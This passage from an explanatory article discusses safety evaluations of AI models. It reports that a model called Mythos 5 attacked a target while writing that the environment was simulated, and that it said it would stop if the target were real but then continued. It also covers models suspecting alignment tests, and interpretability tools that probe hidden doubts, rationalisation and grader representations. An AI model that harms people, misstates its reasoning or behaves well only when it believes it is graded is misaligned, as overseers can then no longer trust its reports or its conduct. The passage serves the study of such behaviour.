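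Beliefs about the test complicate the comparison. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. Attacking a person rightly believed to be fictional is less alarming than attacking a real one, though it still broke the rules of the exercise. Newer Claude models often reasoned that they might be in an alignment test, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models' good behaviour could therefore reflect better objectives or a belief that someone was grading their conduct. Højmark and colleagues' method addresses this kind of question, but they have tried it mostly on short programming tasks.

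AISI recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, given that Mythos 5 also wrote that real people were simulated.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they would not have to rely on its statements. In its September assessment, Anthropic tried this with natural language autoencoders, tools that turn a network's activity at a given moment into a paragraph of plain text. In 234 of Mythos 5's actions, the written reasoning called the environment simulated. In 44 of those (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. Another tool compares the network's activity with the activity that usually precedes a given word. It detected activity associated with words of doubt,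 such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences.

These results are weak evidence that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. The signal was only 1.4 times as common in the suspicious sentences, so it reveals little about any one of them. The autoencoders can also produce false descriptions. In 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 denied doing harm, they repeatedly described it as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoders may only have been describing the text. The company considers the evidence inconclusive on its own and trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

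Researchers asked the research model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 responses, it said it would not, then continued anyway. The autoencoders showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these responses, but no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Ten cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the model's reasoning were biased.

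All these analyses measure the network's activity without changing it, so they cannot show whether a hidden doubt influenced what the model did. To find out, researchers would have to strengthen whatever represents "this is real" in Mythos 5 and see whether the attack stops, much as the clinic could reset a system's internal estimate of the chance of disease.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on beliefs about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite its finding that Claude Fable 5 has different internal states for training environments that are easy to cheat in than for ones that are harder, and that it sometimes represents a grader without mentioning one. Suppressing the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was affecting the model's choices. Most of the changes were in habits of style and presentation, and none involved severe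 misbehaviour.
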